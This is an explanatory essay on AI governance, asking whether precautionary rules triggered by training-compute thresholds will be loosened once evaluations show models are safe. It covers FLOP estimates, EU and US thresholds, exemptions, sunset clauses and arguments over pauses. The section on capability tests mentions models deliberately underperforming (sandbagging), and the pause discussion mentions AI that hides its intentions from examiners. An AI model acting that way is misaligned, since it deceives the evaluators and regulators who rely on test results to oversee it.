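# Temporary or permanent: will precautionary AI rules based on training compute be loosened after evaluations?

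## Compute thresholds and what loosening them would mean

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies to an artificial intelligence (AI) model or its developer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The first such threshold appeared in an executive order that US President Joe Biden issued in October 2023, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article from the Institute for Law & AI. Laws in Europe and several US states have since used compute thresholds to identify frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, and to put extra duties on the companies that build them.

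These rules are precautionary. They apply before anyone has shown harm, because nobody can yet measure the danger well. Their defenders often describe the strictest parts as provisional. Heim and Koessler (2024), who defend the approach at length in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that a threshold may trigger precautionary safeguards, but they want companies to be able to drop those safeguards if they later turn out to be unnecessary. The dispute is over whether the safeguards would be dropped in practice.

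### How to count the operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little as the model processes text. The text comes in tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word. For every token the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, which is two operations. It then spends about twice as much again working out how to adjust the parameters. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and so:

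C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer companies this formula as one acceptable method.

The largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, according to a short description in *AdditiveLLM* (2025), an engineering paper that uses a smaller related model. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a single chip would need about 3,700 years to train the model.

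The formula is rough but good enough to use. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, it gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) also counts operations that the formula leaves out, and its totals for three Llama 2 models are 12 to 20 per cent higher than the formula's. The European Commission allows an error of 30 per cent. Companies may also estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved.

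Errors of that size matter only for models very close to a threshold. Using the wrong parameter count can matter much more. In "sparse" models, each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026) puts one such model, Trinity Large, at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP by counting only its 13 billion active parameters. Counting all 400 billion would give about 4 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

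Definitions of training compute also differ in what they count. EU law includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because in 2024 fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total and many firms might fine-tune the same model.

### Why lawmakers chose it

Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the EU's AI Act sets its training compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26. The big Llama model falls between the two thresholds.

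Compute thresholds are attractive partly because they can apply before a model is finished. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out that different quantities become measurable at different times. Developers already estimate compute before training starts in order to set a budget, whereas test results require a finished model and user numbers require a release. A law that makes a company guard a model against theft during training needs a trigger that exists by then. The European Commission accordingly expects companies to estimate their compute before the main training run begins, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold.

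Compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate and hard to manipulate. A company can train a model to do badly on a particular test, but unless its training methods improve, it cannot cut compute without making the model worse. Outsiders could in principle check the figure, because cloud providers already record how many chip-hours they sell, but such checks are still mostly hypothetical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all three jurisdictions it compared rely on figures from developers and have no independent technical means of verifying them.

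Compute thresholds are useful only if training compute is related to risk. The argument that it is rests on scaling laws, the regular relation between a model's training compute and its error in predicting text. More compute goes with less error, less error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. Heim and Koessler concede that all three links are loose, which makes compute a very crude proxy for risk.

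A compute threshold can cover a large model that is harmless and miss a small, specialised one that is dangerous. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug discovery tool that produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours once its users set it to look for them.

Cost also matters, and its political importance may be underrated. At the chip-rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. A threshold that high leaves out most universities and small firms, so the law doesn't have to exempt them by name.

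### The threshold as a first filter

Because training compute is such a crude measure, Heim and Koessler use the compute threshold only to select models for a closer look. The developer then tests those models, and the results determine which safeguards each one needs. This second stage uses a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stricter safeguards become necessary.

Other fields also use size thresholds to decide what gets extra scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues cite US law, which treats banks with $250 billion or more in assets as systemically important and scrutinizes them more closely. Being that large doesn't mean a bank is about to fail. Similarly, whether a model is above or below 10^25 FLOP does not establish whether it is dangerous.

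The AI Act reflects this by making its threshold a rebuttable presumption, a legal assumption that holds until the company produces enough evidence against it. Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of compute than Heim and Koessler and advise against using it alone, but they also conclude that if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as an initial screen that takes little effort to apply.

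A simple compute screen will catch some models that pose no unusual danger, and regulators should lift the restrictions on those models after testing. If they never do, compute alone determines in practice which models stay restricted, which is what the tests were supposed to determine. The defence of compute thresholds as a first filter therefore depends on companies having a workable way to get the restrictions lifted.

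### What a test can and cannot establish

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Some evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which specialists probe the model by hand and adapt their approach as they go.

Suppose testers ask a model to break into a simulated company network. If it succeeds, they have found a dangerous capability, at least under the test conditions. If it fails, they don't yet know whether the model lacks the skill. They may have phrased the task badly, or the model might manage it with better tools or a little more training. It might even have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

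Ruling out the capability requires showing that the model failed because it is unable to do the task, and not for any of these other reasons. This takes evidence about the quality of the test as well as about the model. Heim and Koessler consider it difficult to prove that a capability is absent, and expect that evaluations may miss many capabilities.

Loosening the rules is therefore harder to justify than tightening them. One success in the simulated network is enough to justify tighter rules, but looser rules require someone to rule the danger out or a regulator to accept a failure to find it as sufficient evidence.

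### Forms and causes of loosening

Loosening covers any lawful reduction of strictness. It can take four forms:

- A higher line: the European Commission raises its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and the big Llama model drops below it.
- Exemption of a model: a company persuades the Commission that its model, although above the line, does not belong with the most advanced ones.
- Lighter duties: a company keeps reporting on its model but may relax the costly security around it after reassuring test results.
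- Expiry: a law contains a sunset clause, under which it lapses after, say, five years unless the legislature renews it.

These ways of loosening a threshold require different evidence. An exemption depends on facts about one model, and the regulator can reverse it. When the European Commission exempts a model, the company must notify the Commission again if those facts change substantially. Raising the threshold depends on a judgment about a whole class of models, including some that nobody has built yet. Expiry needs no evidence, since the rule ends if the legislature does nothing.

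One reason to loosen a threshold is evidence from evaluations. If tests show that models of a certain size pose little risk, regulators can stop treating that size as suspect. Heim and Koessler expect precautionary thresholds to rise as understanding improves.

A second reason is political or commercial pressure. President Trump revoked Biden's order along with many others on entering office, which suggests that he revoked it because of the change of government rather than because of test results.

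The third is obsolescence. As training runs grow, ordinary models pass a threshold that once marked the frontier, and a regulator may raise it merely to keep the number of regulated companies manageable. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that if cheaper chips bring more developers above the threshold and the regulator raises it to spare them the burden, society accepts more risk, because the models have become no safer.

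The reasons for loosening can be hard to tell apart in practice, as the European exemption shows. A company can get it by showing that its model does not match the most advanced models. Good safeguards do not qualify a model, because the European Commission considers that the underlying risk remains and needs continuous management. But the Commission expects the most advanced models to improve over time, so a model could qualify because competitors had overtaken it, even if no one had ruled out any dangerous capabilities. The number of exemptions would therefore be poor evidence that testing had loosened the rules.

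Whether precautionary compute rules are temporary depends on whether they are loosened because of evidence from evaluations. Their defenders promise that the rules will be loosened as tests show that such strictness is unnecessary. Repealing the rules after lobbying or adjusting them for bigger training runs would also loosen them, but neither would fulfill that promise.

### Light and heavy duties

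How much of a burden a permanent threshold would be depends on what it triggers. Lighter rules require companies to report a training run or publish a safety plan. The AI Act is stricter. It requires companies above its threshold to evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, though they may still train and sell the models while they do so.

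Licences and moratoria are more restrictive, because they make training conditional on permission or forbid it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a 2024 US proposal that would have required developers of high-compute models to obtain a permit before training. Proposals for international agreements go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares several, and the four that name compute limits would prohibit training above figures ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Three of the four would also require a licence or monitoring above a lower threshold of 10^22 or 10^25. Under the strictest proposal, the big Llama model would exceed the prohibition limit by a factor of about 36, and even GPT-3, from 2020, would be subject to licensing or monitoring.

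Heim and Koessler suggest that a crude proxy should trigger only requirements that are easy to meet and reverse, and that stricter requirements should have a higher threshold. A ban at 10^24 goes against both parts of that advice, though its advocates want to stop a kind of development, not to set a first filter.

If a reporting duty outlives its purpose, companies keep filing reports that nobody needs, but the waste is limited. An outdated moratorium blocks whatever benefits the missing models would have brought. It is also hard to lift, because models that were never trained can't be evaluated, so the case for lifting it has to rest on smaller models or on theory. Someone could therefore consistently accept a permanent reporting rule and still reject a moratorium that its sponsors call temporary.

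There are four views on what will happen to compute rules. The first is that interim rules become permanent, and the second is that legislators can write them so that they loosen. The third is that governments will drop them before the evidence is available, and the fourth is that strictness should depend on test results instead of compute. The disagreement is about how the effect of a fixed compute threshold changes as technology advances, whether evaluations can ever justify relaxing a rule, and what has happened so far to compute-based laws and to comparable precautionary rules in other fields.

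## The case that interim rules become permanent

In 2023 a group of forecasters, AI researchers and activists held an online debate about pausing AI development. According to *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary, all the participants thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause would help. A successful pause, as they discussed it, would ban frontier models, for example by setting a compute threshold that prohibited training any model with more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4.

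Matthew Barnett, one of the participants, was unsure whether a short pause would do good or harm. He objected that a pause might not stay short, arguing at length that a temporary halt would tend to continue.

### Barnett's indefinite pause

Barnett divides past moratoria on technology into those that ended quickly, such as the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, and those that lawmakers turned into indefinite bans, such as the ones on human cloning. His examples split about evenly, so they don't by themselves show that moratoria usually become permanent. His argument depends instead on his reasons for expecting an AI moratorium to become indefinite, as the ones on cloning did.

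Barnett sees three routes to an indefinite pause. Governments might write an open-ended ban into law from the start. They might announce a short pause and then extend it, as Germany did with its three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011. Or they might keep development legal but add restrictions until almost nobody could meet them, as he thinks has happened in recent history with nuclear power in the United States. Laws with compute thresholds could most easily lead to a pause in this third way, because legislators would not have to vote for a ban or break a promise.

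Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 per cent. He calls a pause indefinite if legal restrictions delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with no regulation, and have no fixed, predictable expiry date. The restrictions need not last forever. By advanced AI he means systems that can automate nearly all human intellectual labour at a running cost below $25 per hour of thinking.

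That estimate is a personal judgment. It covers all three routes, so it is not the chance that a rule its makers call temporary will outlast its purpose. If a strict pause of any kind had a 50 per cent chance of happening, Barnett's range would imply a 20 to 100 per cent chance that it became indefinite. A law like the EU's AI Act would not count as such a pause, because it lets companies train and sell models above its threshold.

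Barnett thinks governments would extend a pause by default, without anyone deciding to make it permanent, because they would require companies to prove their systems safe before training could resume. Nobody knows how to produce such a proof. Many supporters of a pause worry most about an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination, so good behaviour in tests would not be enough. Barnett doubts that companies could meet the standard in decades, or perhaps even centuries.

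A government could accept something weaker than proof, but Barnett argues that the people who asked for a temporary pause would not control it, and that others might want to keep the strict standard because they fear for their jobs or prefer things as they are. Some supporters of a pause also expect the wait to be long. Holden Karnofsky, who would have the world pause now if it were up to him, writes in *We're Not Ready* that even decades might not be enough time to prepare.

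### Why a long pause is frightening to end

While a ban limits training, chip makers keep improving chips and researchers may keep finding better methods. This creates an overhang, a buildup of unused potential. When the ban ends, companies can use all of it at once, and AI may improve in one large jump instead of gradually.

Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the same debate, quantified the effect of hardware progress in *AI pause will likely backfire*. AI chip performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that pace, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. The $70 million that paid for a training run of 10^26 operations in 2024 would pay for one of 1.6 × 10^27 operations ten years later.

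A government could phase out the pause, but companies would still be working through the backlog on top of normal progress. If the phase-out also took ten years, the training compute that a fixed budget could legally buy would grow 256-fold in that decade, doubling every 15 months instead of every 30.

Barnett infers that governments would foresee the jump and hesitate to allow it, so they would extend the pause and face a larger jump at the next decision. This is plausible, but the same forecast could lead a cautious government to lift the pause early, while the jump would still be small. Barnett offers no evidence about which response is more likely.

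The politics of lifting a pause might also get worse with time. Belrose expects the question of when to lift it to become a culture-war issue, almost unconnected with the state of safety research. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of the economist's views, quotes him as arguing that preventing change for a long period would itself alter common attitudes to change. One participant replies that Hanson underrates how much people already favour the status quo, which would make a long pause even easier to maintain.

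But Belrose also argues that a pause that left out major countries would probably come to a hurried end. In her view, those countries would keep developing AI, and political pressure to end the pause would mount as they caught up.

### Putting it off every year

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when it would be best to launch AI far more capable than people. In many of his models, a short pause just before full deployment is worthwhile. But one way he says a pause could backfire is that a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban".

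The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. Bostrom considers the risk lowest when a single company slows down while it is ahead, because the pause ends once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can more easily outlast its usefulness, especially if it comes from a popular movement against AI rather than from technical judgment. An international ban carries the greatest risk because, if tightly enforced, it would prevent development everywhere. The wide membership and strict enforcement that make a ban effective also remove the competition that would otherwise end it.

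In a footnote, Bostrom describes how a pause could continue even though the people in charge always intended to end it. People often discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future. His example is someone who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. Similarly, a government might set a date for lifting a pause, think "not today" when the date arrives, and set another.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that lifting the pause brings a government 1 unit of risk and political trouble in the year it acts and 1.5 units of benefit later. The government gives full weight to the present year and half weight to everything after it.

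Lift this year: −1 + (0.5 × 1.5) = −0.25

Lift next year: −(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 1.5) = +0.25

The government plans to lift the pause next year because lifting it then looks like a gain, while lifting it now looks like a loss. A year later, the downsides of lifting it are immediate again and the government gives them full weight, so it postpones again. This repeats every year, even though the government sincerely means to lift the pause.

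Steady discounting does not have this effect. If each year counted for 80 per cent of the year before, and the benefits came a year after the rules were lifted, acting now would be worth −1 + (0.8 × 1.5) = 0.2. Acting next year would be worth 80 per cent of that, or 0.16, so the government would act now. Large benefits can also end the postponement. If they arrive year by year, each year of delay forfeits a year's worth, and even a government that gives the future half weight will act once one year's benefits exceed the whole cost of lifting the rules.

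Bostrom adds that a delay could keep being extended even if everyone acts consistently. If the people with influence are never very old or very sick, they may have good reason to wait decades for safer AI. By the time those decades have passed, a new group with its own reasons to wait will have replaced them. Elected officials face a shorter version of the same problem, because the danger of lifting a rule falls within their term and much of the benefit may come after it.

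Bostrom presents all this as a theoretical possibility and thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay. He worries more about cases where one actor dominates or an international body has broad discretion over timing. Such delay would also limit what evaluations can achieve. Elsewhere in the paper, he models a planner who tests a system repeatedly and launches it sooner when it passes. Testing improves the outcome in that model, but he stresses that its value depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A government that keeps postponing from year to year does not meet that condition.

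### Hanson on rules that spread

Hanson expects AI rules to persist and grow. In *AI pause regs look risky* (2026), he calls the word "pause" misleading because it suggests that researchers will soon find reliable ways to control AI and that regulators can then relax. He sees little reason to expect such a breakthrough. If the rules last as long as regulators express concern, they could last a long time.

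Falling costs would meanwhile enlarge the regulator's job. Hanson estimates that the cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year over the last four years, so answers that once cost $1 million would now cost $100. His range of three- to thirtyfold a year gives a current cost between about $12,000 and just over $1. These are the costs of using models, so they don't translate directly into training compute, but they support his main point that many more organisations can now afford powerful AI. To keep the same control over systems of a given power, a regulator would have to supervise more and more firms and types of hardware.

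Hanson sees no natural stopping point for regulation, since no clear line separates AI from other software, and regulatory agencies have often expanded their scope even when technology and public opinion did not change. He also considers rules that would cover only the most powerful systems of the day, so that systems of a given ability would face looser rules as stronger ones appeared. He grants that this might make sense but doubts that such rules would stay narrow, because if they held the leading companies back, others would catch up and qualify for regulation too.

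In a companion post, *This time is always different*, Hanson makes a stronger historical claim. He argues that outside forces have sometimes unblocked a change that people had stopped, but that no committee with the power to delay a change until it seemed good has then allowed it. The claim is doubtful when stated that broadly, because medicines regulators hold drugs back until trials satisfy them and then approve some, if slowly. It is more plausible for whole technologies than for single products. Under compute rules, exempting one tested model is like approving a drug, while raising the threshold for every model is closer to unblocking a technology.

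Hanson thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone soon, which makes him less willing than most pause supporters to accept the drawbacks of regulation. His argument that the rules would last and spread doesn't depend on that view. Someone who thought the danger was much greater could agree with it and still want the rules.

### Officials, incumbents and the ratchet

These arguments apply an older theory of government to AI. The economist Milton Friedman summed it up by saying that nothing is so permanent as a temporary government programme. The economic historian Robert Higgs developed the theory more fully in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that governments take on new powers in an emergency and give up only some of them when it passes, so each crisis leaves government larger than it would otherwise have been. Higgs called this a ratchet and said it happens partly because people get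 used to the new powers and stop objecting to them. In a regulatory ratchet, rules likewise tighten after an alarm and do not return to their earlier level.

The ratchet theory predicts that rules adopted in a crisis will be only partly loosened afterwards. A legislature could relax a compute rule after the first alarm had passed without contradicting the theory, as long as the rule stayed stricter than what came before. That makes the theory hard to refute from a single case. Milton Friedman's slogan that nothing is so permanent as a temporary government programme is weaker evidence, because people tend to remember the temporary programmes that survived better than those that lapsed on schedule.

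Officials hold on to rules partly because they are more likely to be blamed for allowing harm than for blocking something beneficial. In *Free to Choose* (1980), Milton and Rose Friedman imagined an official at the US drug regulator. Everyone will know he made a mistake if he approves a drug that harms people, but hardly anyone will notice if he blocks a drug that would have saved lives. An official deciding whether to exempt an AI model is in much the same position.

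Suppose an exemption would benefit the public by 100 units but carry a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does 2,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 20, so the public gains 80 on average and an official should grant the exemption. But if he gets credit for only a tenth of the benefits and blame for the whole accident, he weighs 10 against 20 and refuses. Even an honest and competent official may therefore keep a restriction that the evidence no longer supports.

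Alexander agrees that regulation tends to fail by preventing good things along with bad ones, and cites US nuclear power and medicines as examples. He points out that this might be acceptable to someone who thinks AI could destroy the world, so the objection that rules are too cautious is serious only if the danger is moderate.

Companies can also come to favour a rule. They cannot recover what they have spent on security, testers and lawyers if the rule is repealed, and new competitors would then avoid that expense. Compliance also takes up a smaller share of the largest firms' costs. A fixed bill of $5 million adds about 7 per cent to the cost of a $70 million training run but only 0.5 per cent to that of a $1 billion run.

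Compute thresholds, however, protect incumbents less than most rules do, because smaller rivals don't have to comply until they cross the line. A leading company may want challengers to face the same compliance costs once they reach the threshold, but it may also resent paying those costs while rivals just below it pay nothing. Incumbents' incentives are therefore a weaker reason to expect permanence here than officials' incentives are.

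### What supporters of a pause reply

David Manheim, who argued for a pause in the 2023 debate, was not convinced that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it was irrelevant. That is probably right, but Barnett worries that they would never agree. Manheim did accept Barnett's point that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade.

A commenter on Belrose's essay rejects the idea that a pause should simply end, and describes it as a stop-gap that would make stronger international regulation possible. Manheim similarly proposes an agency, comparable to the US drug regulator, that would approve small models quickly and watch frontier models for signs of danger. The pause could end once the agency was running. Governments know how to set up an agency, so this condition is far easier to meet than proof of safety.

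The proposal's advocates answer Barnett's objection to moratoria, but they also concede much of the general theory. Lasting supervision would replace the temporary ban, and strictness would not return to its earlier level, which is what they want. They can also argue that if releasing an AI nobody can show to be safe might be catastrophic, a rule that blocks it for decades is working as intended. Barnett gives reasons to expect a pause to last, but whether it would last too long depends on how dangerous the blocked systems are, and the two sides disagree about that.

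Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about this in his own name, supports slowing AI development when safety requires it. He thinks a workable regime also needs what he calls greenlighting, a realistic way for developers to win approval for the next stage. The restraint would continue at each new level of development, with standards that companies could meet and regulators could adjust. He warns against very high absolute standards for lifting a restraint, such as formal proof or near-complete consensus that further development is safe.

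Carlsmith would weigh the harms and benefits of each further delay. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he assumes a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent that something other than AI causes an existential catastrophe. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, he calculates, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Suppose a further year of research would cut that risk from 10 per cent to 9.5. Someone who counted only deaths among people now alive would lift the restraint, because the half-point gain is smaller than 0.75, but someone concerned mainly with the survival of civilisation would keep it, because the gain is larger than 0.1.

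A government can meet this standard without proving that anything is safe, so the standard avoids the trap Barnett describes. But it may require the government to lift a restraint while admitting that a serious danger remains, which the official in the drug example would find very hard to approve.

Carlsmith also doubts that anyone could sustain strict international restraint for several decades, given the number of possible developers, changes of political leadership and the difficulty of policing research on algorithms. Alexander reports that most participants in the 2023 debate expected a pause to be temporary because enforcement would become too difficult once people could train advanced AI on a laptop. These are good reasons to doubt that a ban would be permanent, but a ban that collapses because nobody can enforce it would end regardless of the test results.

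### How much applies to reporting and testing duties

Most of this argument concerns moratoria, and some of it doesn't apply to lighter rules. If companies may keep training larger models while they report on them, no overhang builds up, so ending the reporting requirement would not cause a sudden jump in capabilities. Hanson's complaint that people cannot learn to control systems they have prevented from existing doesn't apply either, because the models exist and regulators learn from the tests.

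Reporting and testing may also help when governments lack the evidence to decide whether to adopt a rule or lift one. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much evidence before regulating can lead to systematic neglect of certain risks. Barnett's warning about proof is the reverse case, in which governments demand too much evidence before they deregulate. A duty to test gives supporters and opponents of a rule evidence to argue from without keeping the model off the market in the meantime.

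The arguments about postponement and blame apply almost unchanged to rules milder than a ban. Only the ratio of costs to benefits mattered in the numerical example, so a government can put off repealing a minor filing duty just as it can put off ending a ban. An official who exempts a model from testing risks the same blame if the model later does harm.

Light duties also provoke less resistance than bans. AI companies, and everyone hoping to benefit from better models, would have a strong reason to fight a training ban every year. A yearly report is a small burden, and few politicians would work to abolish it. Alexander similarly suggests that regulation might be more stable than a total stop, because many industries stay heavily regulated forever and hardly anyone complains. Reporting duties may therefore be more likely than moratoria to become permanent, though a permanent reporting duty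 does less damage than a permanent moratorium.

Testing duties could do more damage if regulators made permission to release a model depend on the results. A company that only has to test its model and publish the findings can still release it, but one that must first satisfy a regulator may wait indefinitely if the regulator demands proof. This is Barnett's third route to an indefinite pause. Barnett has some sympathy for licences to deploy powerful AI as an alternative to a pause, but says his view would depend on the details. The amount of evidence an applicant had to provide would matter most.

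## The case that compute rules can be written to loosen

Much of the argument for permanence depends on inertia. Barnett and Bostrom describe restrictions that continue because ending them takes a decision, and the people in charge keep putting that decision off. But legislators can choose whether inertia keeps a law in place or ends it, because they can pass a law that continues until someone repeals it or one that expires unless someone renews it. On this view, a precautionary compute rule can loosen if its drafters include a way to loosen it.

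### Why a threshold would move

Heim and Koessler think regulators will very likely have to update any compute threshold, above all because they will learn more about which models are dangerous. They also discuss several other changes, some of which favor raising the threshold and others lowering it.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. As it improves, smaller training runs produce models as capable as the ones that worried lawmakers, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the same improvements put such models within reach of startups and universities, and the burden of complying with the rules is a reason to raise it.

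Attackers and defenders change too. If software companies use AI to fix security holes faster than criminals can find them, a model with a given skill at hacking does less harm than it once would have, and the threshold could stay where it is or rise. If more criminals start using AI, the threshold might have to fall. A capability evaluation can't show which of these is happening, because it measures only what the model can do.

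Regulators would also have to decide how far to raise the threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that techniques developers apply after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, and suggests that regulators could leave a safety buffer for this. Suppose tests showed that models without these enhancements become dangerous only at 10^27 FLOP. A 30-fold buffer would put the threshold at about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a 5-fold buffer would put it at 2 × 10^26. The EU could then raise its threshold of 10^25 about 3-fold or 20-fold, rather than the 100-fold that would be possible without a buffer.

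Heim and Koessler want regulators to check at least every couple of months whether the threshold needs changing. They also criticise the AI Act's guidance on updates, which lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as example reasons to change the threshold but omits better understanding of which models are risky. The list is only illustrative, so the European Commission might still act on test results. The omission is still odd, because the defence of compute thresholds relies so much on learning from tests.

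Bommasani and colleagues would let regulators replace the measure as well as change the threshold. Switching from training compute to the number of users would loosen the rule for companies with huge research models that few people use and tighten it for companies with small, popular models. They received more than 60 responses to their draft. Respondents disagreed about how useful compute thresholds are, but many stressed that thresholds must adapt.

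Even where people agree that thresholds should change, legislators still have to choose how. There are at least seven ways to do this, and the most important difference between them is what happens if nobody acts.

### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

A rule with a sunset clause loosens unless its supporters win a new vote to keep it. Bostrom gives the example of a decision that people always prefer to take tomorrow. Under a sunset clause, if a government put off such a decision for another year, the restriction would expire.

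Under a sunset clause, a legislature may renew a rule without reviewing it, or deadlock and let it lapse while the danger remains. If a training ban expires, it also releases the whole overhang at once. A legislature could reduce that problem by having the ban expire before the reporting duties.

Under a mandatory review, an agency must examine by a set date whether the threshold still serves its purpose and publish a recommendation. The rule changes only if someone with the power to change it acts on that recommendation. Even so, a published recommendation to loosen the rule may make that more likely, because officials who keep the rule have to explain why, and some of the blame shifts to the reviewers if loosening turns out to be a mistake.

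A review can fail because its readers ignore it or because it comes too late. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in large training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. At that rate, compute would grow 16-fold in the two years between biennial reviews and about 1,000-fold if reviews were five years apart. A five-year interval, which might be reasonable for a rule about factory emissions, would leave a compute threshold far out of date for most of the time between reviews.

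### Letting an agency move the number

Legislators can avoid much of this delay by letting an agency change the threshold. Biden's executive order, the AI Act and California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 all included this power. The old threshold stays in place until the agency changes it.

How fast an agency can act depends on its procedures. US agencies normally publish a proposed rule, collect comments and then issue a final one. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that Congress could authorise interim final rules, which take effect before the public comments on them. Agencies can already skip the usual steps for "good cause", but opponents may challenge that decision in court. Congress would also have to clearly grant the power to change the threshold, because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous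 statutes.

Lawmakers can also leave detailed duties out of the statute. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, points to the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Officials can revise expectations through the code without amending the law. The EU has also set up an AI Office with more than 125 staff and a panel of 60 independent experts to advise it.

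These arrangements make rules easier to tighten as well as to loosen. Uuk mostly describes duties being added. The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI, and negotiators added obligations for general-purpose models as those models became more important. This is good evidence that European institutions can adapt a law to a new danger, but it is little evidence of whether they would withdraw a duty after reassuring tests. An official who fears blame for an accident has the same reasons for caution whether a parliament or an agency has the power to loosen the rules.

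Winter and Bullock (2026) are less confident that good drafting is enough. In *Radical Optionality*, they warn that regulatory regimes are stickier than people might expect and that changing course can be difficult and costly. Winter has also recommended ways of updating thresholds, as a co-author of *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

Winter and Bullock would avoid heavy rules for now and spend generously on expertise, information and flexible legal powers, so that governments can regulate well if the need becomes clear. As an example of what happens when legislators try to guess where a technology is going, they cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Under their approach, inertia would favour light regulation, since an agency that did nothing would leave its stronger powers unused. Someone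 who thinks severe danger could arrive before governments recognise it would find this default too risky.

### Letting a company rebut the presumption

Under a rebuttable presumption, the company starts the process by applying for an exemption. If it never applies, or the regulator never answers, the rule still covers the model.

Exempting individual models on application is the best fit for evidence about a single model, but a company may not find it worth applying. Suppose an exemption would save $5 million over the model's commercial life, and assembling the evidence would cost $1 million. With a 15 per cent chance of success, the expected saving is $750,000, which is less than the cost of the evidence, so the company shouldn't apply. With a 50 per cent chance, the expected saving is $2.5 million and it should. A regulator that demands near-proof of harmlessness will therefore receive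 few applications, and people might take the low number as a sign that the threshold is in the right place.

The legislature could set a deadline after which an agency's silence counts as consent. US merger law works roughly this way. Companies notify the government of a large merger and may complete it if the waiting period, usually 30 days, ends without objection. A similar deadline for AI exemptions would stop an agency from blocking an exemption by not deciding, though an overworked agency might let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline.

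Companies should probably not decide for themselves whether they qualify. Bommasani and colleagues draw this lesson from an earlier AI policy in New York, which let companies determine whether the rules covered them, and many then reported nothing.

### A threshold that follows the frontier

A relative threshold moves with the training compute of the largest model. Heim and Koessler give the example of a threshold one order of magnitude below the model with the most training compute. If that model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and Llama 3.1 405B, at a little under 4 × 10^25, would already be exempt from the extra duties.

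If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, a record-setting model would leave the regulated group after about 20 months, when the new record was ten times higher. If it doubled each year, this would take about 40 months. Nobody would have to vote, apply or issue a decision, but the regulator would need a reliable figure for the largest training run, which developers may prefer to keep secret.

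As with the European exemption, a model could escape the duties because competitors had overtaken it, whether or not anyone had tested it. One extraordinarily large training run could also exempt many models at once, including others from the same company. And if training runs stopped growing, the rules would stop loosening, even if years of tests had shown that the models still covered were harmless.

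Heim and Koessler think that regulators should be able to adjust even an automatic threshold when they learn more about risk. Regulators could then keep a dangerous older model under the rule or exempt a harmless new one, but someone would again have to act.

### Regulating large developers instead of large models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose abandoning the compute threshold as the main trigger for regulation. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The duties would apply to the company's risky activities as a whole, including how it guards secret algorithms and checks its employees.

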